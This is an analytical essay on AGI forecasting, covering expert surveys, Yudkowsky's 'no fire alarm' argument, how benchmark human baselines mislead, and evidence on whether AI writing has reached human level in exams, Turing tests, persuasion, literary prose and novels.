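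### A survey of doubters

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. People often cite the survey as proof that experts expect AGI to be far off, although the question was only about current approaches.

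AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them from academia and about a fifth students. They could choose which topics to answer. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with physical bodies. If a share in that range answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent represents about 110 to 200 people.

The question is also about a method rather than a date, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 with the help of one new idea could correctly answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was already in use by March 2025, but companies have since expanded it greatly, and respondents may disagree about whether the expanded training is the old approach or a new one.

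The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists specific weaknesses that the association's panel identified, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of past events, and gaps in causal reasoning. The criticism of planning has held up least well, at least for software. The best time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour when the report came out, and it is now about a work week. Most respondents also thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This looks wrong because language models have since solved research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, although the proof checkers that verify such work are symbolic programs.

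Experts have no track record in predicting AGI, as Sarma and colleagues note, but they now have one on a related question. In another 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it an 81 percent chance. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Arguments based on the limits of current methods have failed before. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a well-known 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency in it. That assumption failed when developers built systems that learned from raw text. Even if today's systems do lack important abilities, that may be weak evidence about how long they will lack them.

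### Organizations that change slowly

Even if every missing ability arrived next year, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan would still expect the transformation to take much longer. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation.

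If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, AI that makes discovery instantaneous reduces the total from ten years to seven. Halving the testing time would save more. Kapoor and colleagues also favor working on the bottleneck, and complain that people often end the discussion once they have found it. They want researchers to ask what stops companies from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change. The lag therefore depends partly on people's choices, so forecasters can't infer it from how fast earlier technologies spread.

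Their second claim is about ability, not adoption. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a July study of two cases in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. Before the experiments, 12 of the coauthors recorded their expectations. Seven gave the agents no more than a 30 percent chance of success, and seven expected a lack of creativity and judgment to cause any failure. These predictions don't establish why the papers failed. The study also covers only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models. But METR's staff reached a similar verdict on newer models in November, when they found that none of the evaluations those models had designed were useful. Of the alleged gaps in ability, the evidence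 of late 2026 supports this one best.

Patel calls the argument from slow adoption "cope". His reply, borrowed from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy almost at once without anyone redesigning it around them, and AGI could do the same. It could read a company's entire message archive in minutes, and an employer that liked one copy could hire a thousand more without the risk of a bad hire. Patel concludes that if companies still aren't using AI for most of their work, the AI isn't good enough.

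This is a strong reply to the idea that companies must first reorganize. Some software companies let AI write nearly all their code soon after it became good enough, which supports the reply, though software companies are unusually quick to adopt new tools. The reply is much weaker against limits outside the company. An immigrant surgeon needs a license before operating, and hiring more brilliant employees won't shorten a three-year trial to one year. Kapoor and colleagues note that self-driving cars face resistance despite being safer than human drivers.

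Businesses buy far less AI labor than they would if it could replace most office workers. Patel attributes this to missing abilities, while his opponents attribute it to slow adoption. The more of this shortfall one explanation accounts for, the less remains for the other to explain, so a forecaster who adds a long delay for each may be counting the same evidence twice.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5 percent a year as 2055 to 2060, some 10 to 15 years after his median for the automation of remote work. This lag is only approximate because he made the two estimates on separate occasions. Someone who accepts it but expects AI to be capable of all remote work by 2030 should expect such growth between 2040 and 2045.

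## The view that passing a milestone says little about what remains

Every forecast described so far uses something AI can already do to estimate when it will be able to do the rest. Some skeptics reject this inference because they think nobody knows how much is missing between a given achievement and AGI. They don't necessarily expect AGI to come late.

### No agreed signal

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no sign will establish that AGI is ten, five or two years away. There may be signs, like smoke under a door, but people will always be able to dispute them. He cites a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people in a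 group fear looking foolish and take each other's calm as a sign that all is well. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and he expects no such event before AGI.

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from earlier inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. A person who can't see how to do something feels equally far from it whether it is two years away or fifty. These cases show that leading experts can miss an imminent breakthrough, but we can't estimate how often that happens from two chosen examples.

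A reader of the essay compares the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the final roll. AI research differs because breakthroughs accumulate. If AGI needed exactly five breakthroughs and each took 20 rolls on average, the first would cut the expected wait from 100 rolls to 80. But Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how many are needed. If each breakthrough instead has a one-in-five chance of being the last one needed, the expected wait starts at 100 rolls and is still 100 after any breakthrough that isn't the last.

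He also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50 to 60 percent, and within months a paper reported about 70 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years shouldn't rule out AGI for decades. That doesn't quite follow, because AGI requires many abilities at once, and someone can be confident that AI won't have all of them in ten years without knowing which ones it will lack in two.

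He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publicly dismissing worries about AGI until the very end, but Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He also expected people to keep disagreeing about the date, and their estimates still differ by decades.

Katja Grace (2021), who led several of the surveys of AI researchers, doubts that the lack of an alarm matters much. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed seated even while a fire alarm rang. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence builds up and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking early. This is a good reply to the claim that society will stay paralyzed without an alarm, but it leaves open how much a careful forecaster can learn from a milestone, which depends on how milestones mislead.

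### Tasks that need less than people thought

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. A program that played chess well had seemed likely to reason well too, because for a long time the only good chess players were people, who can also reason about other things. Yudkowsky thinks we learned a little from the win about progress toward AGI, and much more about chess being easier than it looked.

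He expects this to happen repeatedly because of a selection effect that makes the earliest impressive achievements the most misleading. Suppose people believe that ten tasks each require 10 units of general ability, when the true requirements range from 2 to 20. As AI improves, it will first master the task that needs only 2 units, and anyone who still believes the original estimate will conclude that AI has five times as much general ability as it does.

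Yudkowsky does consider some milestones informative. When DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered Go, he took it as evidence that existing methods would go further toward generality than he had thought, because AlphaGo relied on fairly general learning techniques. By the same reasoning, a language model's essay is more informative than a chess victory, because the training that made the essay possible also produced the model's other abilities.

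Exam results can also mislead, as olympiad medals showed. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam by drawing on a vast store of text, without the memory, reliable reasoning or respect for facts that practicing law requires.

Newman also thinks that solving part of a problem reveals how much of it remains. In *The AI Progress Paradox* he uses the example of self-driving cars. Engineers can't learn how a car handles debris until it can stay in its lane, and it will rarely encounter a fire crew until it has driven many miles. He knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. He concluded that forecasts based on current abilities tend to be too early, and that AGI was probably decades away.

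Yudkowsky describes the opposite bias, in which researchers judge the remaining work by how hard it would be with today's tools. In his experience, though, a graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. Both biases are plausible, and nobody has shown which is larger. Kapoor and colleagues now consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, so a field can still reach a goal that for years kept turning out to be further away than expected.

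### A book by a computer

If the milestone is "a computer writes a book", AI reached it in 1984. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half-Constructed* (Racter, 1984) credits a program, Racter, as an author. The introduction claims that a computer wrote the rest of the book and that people corrected only the spelling. One passage begins, "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow."

William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter developed Racter, which ran on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. In the introduction, reproduced in the online archive UbuWeb, Chamberlain compares the method to drawing slips of paper from piles. The rules of grammar determine which pile comes next, regardless of what is written on the slips. The program also kept some randomly chosen words and reused them later, which, Chamberlain (1984) admits, gave the prose a continuity that might at first pass for coherent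 thought.

Newman doubts that anyone would have published the book if a person had written it. *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard*, a scholarly essay, adds that naming Racter as the author hides the human work of developing and promoting it. An AI-written novel could likewise become a *New York Times* bestseller, one of the survey's milestones, because readers were curious about its author.

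This is the easiest problem to fix. Judges can read the book without knowing who wrote it, and the rules can forbid people from editing the text or choosing the best of many attempts. Racter shows why a milestone should be worded carefully, but it isn't evidence against a milestone that includes these safeguards.

### When the human score is noisy

"Human level" on a benchmark can mean very little, even though benchmarks have precise rules. A test of two-choice questions might have an answer key that is wrong 5 percent of the time, so a perfect reader would score 95 percent. Hurried workers who misread one question in ten would score about 86 percent, and the test's designers might publish that as the human baseline. A model that misreads 4 percent of the questions would score about 91 percent, five points above "human level", while still making mistakes that a careful person would not.

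*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best systems outscored people on six of the ten language-understanding tasks in SuperGLUE. On the yes-or-no questions, people scored 89 percent and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. But the human score came from only 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test, and sampling error alone makes such a score uncertain by about six points either way. On another task, the workers who supplied the human score earned $3.60 an hour. Some of the answers in the key were also wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable shampoo, but the key marked as true the claim that washing your hair with it is bad.

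ChatGPT did worse on several SuperGLUE tasks than both people and specialized systems trained for those tasks. A forecaster who relied on SuperGLUE would therefore have ranked ChatGPT below the specialized systems, even though it was more general.

Human scores also vary with the test conditions, even in better-run tests. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about images. People answered 67 percent correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 published benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 reported no human score.

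A test can also stop distinguishing between models before they equal the best people. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as a river *bank* or a savings *bank*. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the suspicious answers, which led to 211 corrections and the removal of 56 questions. The leading models then scored about 95 percent, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. On the hardest questions the lexicographers often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.54:

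κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The best models still did slightly worse than the lexicographers on the finest distinctions, but the difference was no longer detectable under most schemes that merged similar senses.

Better human baselines would help. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would rate each question by the share of the world's population, *p*, that could answer it:

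level = −log_B(p)

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. No test has sampled the whole world's population, so this proposal uses a language model to adjust the results of existing tests. Its human scale is therefore partly an AI's estimate of how people would perform. Either proposal would make "human level" more precise, but forecasters would still have to work out what level makes AI transformative.

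### What a forecaster can still learn

Many milestones together can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4, and AI is 1.5 times as likely to pass a certain milestone now if AGI is that close as it is if AGI is further off. Passing the milestone raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27 percent. Passing five independent milestones of the same strength multiplies the original odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, which raises the probability to about 65 percent.

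The weak point is the assumption that the milestones are independent. Newman compares AI's successes up to 2023 to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which would be no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France. He thought that essays, exams and summaries were one kind of task, because a new employee could do them in the first five minutes on the job, without background knowledge or repeated revision. If five milestones amount to one achievement, the forecaster should stop at 27 percent.

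Scores on many tests rise together, which is why Epoch AI can put them on a common scale. This suggests a shared ability, but that ability could still be narrow, since most of those tests are self-contained questions. AI's later success at other kinds of task is a stronger reply to Newman. Models now complete software projects that take a person about a week, which requires the planning and revision he thought were missing, and they work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. Newman wrote that new theorems, discoveries and designs across several fields would be strong evidence of an important advance. Romero and colleagues give another reason for optimism about milestones. People and AI tend to fail on the same questions once researchers measure difficulty well.

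A skeptic who ignores all such evidence also runs into a problem of arithmetic. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(AGI soon) = P(pass) × P(AGI soon, given pass) + P(fail) × P(AGI soon, given fail)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by a given date at 30 percent, and AI has an even chance of passing the next milestone. If failure would lower the estimate to 20 percent, success must raise it to 40. So someone who cites AI's failures as evidence that AGI is far off can't also say that its successes are no evidence that AGI is closer. Yudkowsky avoids this inconsistency, since he did change his mind after AlphaGo. He holds that such evidence changes the odds but never determines a date, a position that is much harder to refute.

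The Metaculus essay that tallied surprising milestones comes close to agreeing with him. It recommends tracking milestones but doesn't treat them as a fire alarm. It argues that if narrow advances can surprise forecasters, a transformative one can too.

### Testing the essay as a milestone

Newman proposes four criteria for a good milestone. "Writes a convincing essay" does poorly on most of them.

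| Criterion | How the essay does |
|---|---|
| Clearly defined and easy to evaluate | Fails as worded, because it leaves open whom the essay must convince. The 2016 survey's version, with high grades and plagiarism detectors, does better. |
| Indicates real economic and social impact | Mostly fails. A school essay has little economic value, although businesses pay for plenty of other short writing. |
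| Measures the thing of interest directly | Passes if the forecaster cares about prose, but fails if the forecaster cares about general ability. |
| Can't be met by a trick | Partly passes. Racter's method would not earn a high grade, but someone could generate 100 essays and submit the best. |

The third criterion matters most for forecasting AGI. A teacher assigns an essay on whaling to find out whether the student has learned the material and can build an argument from it. A language model took in the material during training, so its essay is better evidence of knowledge than of an ability to learn. Romero and colleagues found that current AI is strongest, relative to people, in knowledge.

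Good replacements are hard to find. Newman thinks only two of his own candidates meet all the criteria: excelling at the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. The Putnam is an odd choice because it is a self-contained exam, much like the bar exam he criticizes.

Milestones based on real work are flawed in a different way, because the work changes as AI improves. Suppose forecasters track what share of a software project's open requests AI can resolve. That share will stay near zero however good AI becomes, because AI will already have resolved every request it can. Newman relays a partial solution, which is to count the completed requests that AI resolved without help. The equivalent for writing would be the share of published reports that AI wrote without human correction. RAND's mostly machine-written study would not count, because people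 had to correct the drafts.

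## Has AI writing reached human level?

AI writing has mostly reached human level for short pieces. AI models have outscored students in exams and passed for human in online chats. After special training, one model also wrote passages that expert readers preferred to the work of trained writers. There is much less evidence about whole books, and most of it suggests that models still fall short.

Whether AI writing has reached human level depends on the test, partly because each experiment compares AI with different people. A model could write better than most undergraduates and still be far worse than the best living novelists.

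### Passing as human

In the simplest kind of Turing test, a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) ran this version online with members of the public. With the best prompt tested, GPT-4 convinced judges it was a person in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 66 percent for real people. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20 percent, slightly less than ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated the experiment under controlled conditions with five-minute chats. The rates were 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people.

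Turing's own game is harder for the machine because the interrogator questions both a person and a machine and can compare them. Jones and Bergen used that format in an experiment they first reported in 2025. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that nearly 500 undergraduates and paid online volunteers took part. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a model side by side for five minutes, then picked the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. Models also passed in a replication with 15-minute chats.

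A perfect imitation would score 50 percent in this format, so to score 73 percent, GPT-4.5 must have shown more of what judges expect from a person than the actual people did. Bergen thinks it won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. Its score fell to 36 percent without instructions telling it what sort of character to play, and Bergen suggested that models could act human but were not as good at working out how to do so.

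Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish in May 2026 and expected the model to fail, since it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took slang as a sign of a person. Questions that probed language models' known weaknesses worked better.

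Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That standard is easier to meet with fewer judges. On their scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the judges scored 0.03, but with a sample of 36, the true score could have been about 0.36. The larger American experiment is better evidence for this reason. In both experiments, the model only had to match an ordinary person typing casual answers to a stranger.

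### Earning good marks

University exams set a high standard for AI writing, and markers have no reason to think they are part of an experiment. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues secretly submitted 63 sets of unedited GPT-4 answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers graded them anonymously alongside 1,134 submissions from undergraduates. GPT-4's grades were on average about half a grade boundary higher than the students', or roughly five percentage points, and markers raised concerns about only four of its submissions.

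Most of those exams limited answers to 200 words. Only 17 of the AI submissions were 1,500-word essays. The 14 in a second-year course did better than the students' essays, while the three in a final-year course did worse. Three essays are too few to show that GPT-4 was worse at advanced work. The exams were also unsupervised, so some students may have used AI themselves.

Other blind marking gave similar results. *The model student* reports that GPT-4 matched or beat the average student in seven of nine graduate biomedical exams, and beat every student in four. In one course, two sets of its answers initially earned full marks, then received zero because they were so alike that the marker suspected plagiarism. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), markers gave students' physics essays an average of 66.2 and AI-written ones 66.4.

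AI models' marks on law exams have risen quickly. Professors at the University of Maryland found that GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D. Three semesters later, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025), OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B on the same curve as the students. If the professors knew which answers came from o3, these grades are weaker evidence than blind marking would provide. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that when the professors tried GPT-5.5 in 2026, it did not noticeably outperform o3. Progress may have slowed, but an exam written for students is also a poor way to detect further progress once a model earns A+s.

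Comparing AI with the teachers avoids that ceiling. Stanford (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between AI answers and other professors' answers to questions about contract law. The professors preferred the AI answers 75 percent of the time. Explaining the law to a student is a narrower skill than legal scholarship, but the people AI outperformed were experts in the subject.

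### Persuading

GPT-4 could already persuade people about as well as other people could. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held short online debates, some against another participant and some against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without that information, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

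Those human debaters were ordinary volunteers. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested written political messages on nearly 5,000 Americans. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive overall as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

Outside experiments, AI writing can lose its advantage if readers suspect that AI wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written, although the program banned such essays. The essays had improved since ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, applicants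 who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who did not. The comparison adjusted for around 400 characteristics, but unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain part of the gap.

In their experiment, five admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written, even after adjustment for quality, which supports the idea of a penalty. Fiction readers may be more forgiving. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labeling a short story as human or AI made no reliable difference to its ratings. A likely reason is that an admissions essay is supposed to be evidence about the applicant, whereas a story can succeed whoever wrote it.

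### Being preferred by readers

The best direct comparison of AI with trained writers is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Nearly all of its 28 writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, and several have since won major fellowships or signed with large publishers. They were asked to write excerpts of at most 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. For each excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

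GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as 28 writers. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts, never including their own, without knowing who or what had written them. Another 516 college-educated general readers also judged pairs blind. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which seems to draw on the writers' judgments, reports that they preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of cases. But the general readers already thought the AI excerpts were better written.

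The experts changed their verdict after GPT-4o was trained on each author's books, preferring the AI excerpt in 62 percent of cases. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, divided them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the test was based on. On writing quality alone, a statistical model of the individual judgments estimated a 58 percent chance that experts would prefer the AI excerpt and a 70 percent chance that general readers would.

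Training seems to have helped partly by removing stylistic flaws. Experts had penalized the untrained models' passages for features such as clichés, and the trained models used far fewer of the patterns that make AI writing recognizable. Training was also cheap, at a median of $81 per author. Many of the 21 writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

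This experiment is strong evidence that AI can match emerging professionals at writing a page of literary prose, but the task suited the model. The outline came from a passage that a famous author had already written, so neither side had to invent the content. The model had also been trained on exactly this exercise, using the author's whole body of work. The human contestants were imitating another author, which is not how novelists usually show their talent. The authors being imitated did not compete, so the experiment can't show that AI writes as well as they do.

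A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 tested newer AI writing on a much larger audience. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54 percent preferred the AI passages. *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026) notes that Claude had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions, so the contest was not quite even. *AI or human writing passages* (FlowingData, 2026) adds that such short passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favor people.

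Human judges are important here because automated ones can be badly biased. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that on a popular creative-writing benchmark graded by AI, models score 81 to 84, while collections of human writing that include *New Yorker* stories score 44 to 78. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that AI judges strongly favored AI stories, even when authorship was hidden. The AI markers in the physics study gave AI essays lower scores than student ones, so the bias isn't universal. Still, a high score from an AI judge is poor evidence that people will like a story.

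### Recognizing AI text

People recognize AI writing better than chance but make many mistakes. One group of admissions officers would be more suspicious of a randomly chosen AI essay than of a randomly chosen human one about 70 percent of the time. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers judged 32 research proposals and correctly identified 79 percent of the AI proposals and 72 percent of the human ones. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 classified all 32 correctly.

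Software has become far better than most people at detecting AI writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news and fiction. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and misclassified one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. Pangram, a specialized detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, did equally well on the AI texts and misclassified no human ones. On a smaller sample, general-purpose models' accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55 percent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

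These results pose a problem for the Direct Approach, which infers competence from a judge's inability to tell a model's writing from a person's. The documents averaged about 750 words, so a good judge can usually identify ordinary AI writing within the length of a short essay. By that standard, AI has not reached human level even at essays, although its essays earn better marks than many students' do. Judges may recognize AI writing by its style even when it is no worse than a person's.

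Further training can also remove that style. In the literary experiment, Pangram flagged 97 percent of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3 percent of those from models trained on an author's books. Newer detectors might catch more of the latter, but the result shows that at least some of the usual signs of AI writing come from how developers train their models.

### Holding up over a whole book

A novel takes much more than good pages, and AI models struggle to sustain tension even in short stories. *Spoiler Alert* measures tension by testing how predictable a story's ending is as the story unfolds. *New Yorker* stories kept an average of 52 percent of their peaks in tension, compared with 23 percent for AI stories, because the models resolved each question almost as soon as they had raised it. *StoryScope* (2026) found that software could often tell human stories from those of different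 models using only their narrative choices, not their style.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) concludes that models still struggle to reproduce the experience of reading a novel, or even long fan fiction. They can now process much more text at once, but they have trouble keeping a long narrative coherent and tend to produce stories that are too alike. Readers can easily miss this similarity when comparing two passages blind, but it may bore them after several AI novels, even if they enjoyed the first.

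AI books are nevertheless reaching readers. *StoryScope* reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20 percent of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after a detector estimated that AI had generated about 78 percent of it. These cases show that AI-written novels can be published, even by a major publisher, but not that they are as good as professional novels.

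Sales and prizes would be better evidence if anyone knew how much AI had contributed. *Did AI write the French book of the year?* (Thomas, 2026) reports that *C'était ça ou mourir*, a debut novel by the Haitian-born writer Thélyson Orélien, sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks and won several prizes. An anonymous account on X later announced that Pangram had identified parts of it as AI-written. The organizers of the Prix Goncourt, France's top literary prize, then removed the book from their longlist, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orélien and his publisher deny that he used AI. If he wrote it without AI, its success isn't evidence of how well AI writes. The very low error rates that Desai and colleagues measured were for English texts, so they don't settle a dispute over a French novel.

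Writers who openly use AI vary widely in how much they use it. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* describes the Hoshi award, a Japanese short-story competition whose organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly created with AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used it. The top winner had apparently used it only to invent the name of a disease, while another had heavily rewritten material from ChatGPT. These wins therefore don't show what AI could have done alone.

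### How fast the thresholds fell

The dates below show when someone tested an ability or published the result. Models may have had the ability earlier.

| What AI achieved | People it was compared with | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher marks in most of the exams at Reading | Undergraduates | GPT-4 | Summer 2023 |
| Passing as human in a three-player test | Undergraduates and paid volunteers | GPT-4.5, with a persona | 2025 |
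| Several top grades in law exams | Law students | o3 | Spring 2025 |
| Political messages as persuasive as experts' | Persuasion experts | GPT-4 | 2025 or earlier |
| Literary passages that experts preferred | MFA-trained writers | GPT-4o, trained on one author | October 2025 |
| Legal explanations that professors preferred | Law professors | – | June 2026 |
| A novel as good as a professional's | Professional novelists | – | Not shown |

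OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by that summer it was earning better marks than most of the students at Reading. The literary experiment appeared 31 months after the release. In short pieces, AI therefore went from good student work to the level of emerging professionals in at most about two and a half years. The interval was probably shorter, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and someone could have run the same experiment sooner.

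That speed applies to prose of about a page, written from a detailed outline by a specially trained model. Experts clearly preferred human writing to that of 2024 models without the special training. Current models may do better without it, but the *Times* quiz can't establish that because its judges weren't experts.

### The experiment that would decide the rest

A blind test of complete novels would settle most of the remaining uncertainty about whether AI writing has reached human level. An organizer would commission new novels from professional writers and give models the same brief of a few sentences, so that the models had to invent the plot as well as write the prose. No person would edit the models' novels or pick the best ones. Readers who already enjoy the genre would then read one human and one AI novel from start to finish and say which was better.

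The test would need many books, because a single pair is weak evidence about novelists or models in general. Suppose readers preferred the AI novel in 20 of 40 pairs. The model's true win rate would probably be between 34 and 66 percent, which would rule out a large human advantage but not a small one. At $25,000 per manuscript, the price Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated for their writers, 40 human novels would cost $1 million.

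Readers should judge each novel after the first chapter and again at the end. If the AI novels did well at first but lost by the end, the remaining weakness would be sustaining a long story. If they were already losing after one chapter, models would still have trouble with prose or invention. To test AI against the best living writers, the organizer would have to commission novelists who have won major prizes. Both expert and general readers would have to judge the books, since the two groups disagreed about even one-page pieces by the untrained models.

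## Did the milestones fall in the forecast order?

The milestones did not fall in the forecast order. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were roughly right about how many tasks AI would master by early 2023, but much worse at predicting which ones. In 2023, researchers expected AI to wire a house and write a good machine-learning paper years before it solved a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem within three years, but nobody has yet shown that it can do either of the other tasks.

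### The near-term tasks from 2016

In February 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities checked the 32 narrow tasks for which the 2016 respondents had forecast dates. It judged that AI had done ten of them, and the respondents' median answers implied about nine by then.

It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

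Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long, so they judged the general pace about right.

The score is weaker evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks a 31 percent chance, the share that AI had done, would also have scored 0.21. That comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knew the share in advance and Rethink Priorities rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down. When Rethink Priorities randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers did know something about the order, although one shuffle is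 a rough test.

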